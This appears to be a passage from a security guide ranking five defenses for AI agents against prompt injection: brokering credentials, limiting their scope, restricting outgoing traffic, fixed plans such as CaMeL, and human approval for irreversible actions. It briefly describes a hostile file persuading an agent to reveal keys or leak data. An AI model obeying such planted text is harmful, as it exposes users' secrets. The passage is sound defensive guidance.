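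1. Remove credentials from prompts, working folders and environment variables, and put a broker in front of the services that need them. The agent can't reveal a key it never had, however persuasive the file is.
2. Reduce what each remaining credential can do. A broker will still carry out a harmful request if its rules permit it.
3. Restrict outgoing traffic by account and action as well as by address. This comes third because a useful agent needs some way to send data out, and each route is a possible leak.
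4. Use a fixed plan, as in CaMeL, for predictable jobs that involve strangers' files. It gives stronger guarantees than training does, but it costs more and can't handle every task.
5. Ask a person about the few actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, new sharing permissions and changes to the agent's own settings.

An operator should choose a more resistant model early because it makes all five steps safer and usually takes little effort to adopt, but it does not replace any of the steps.
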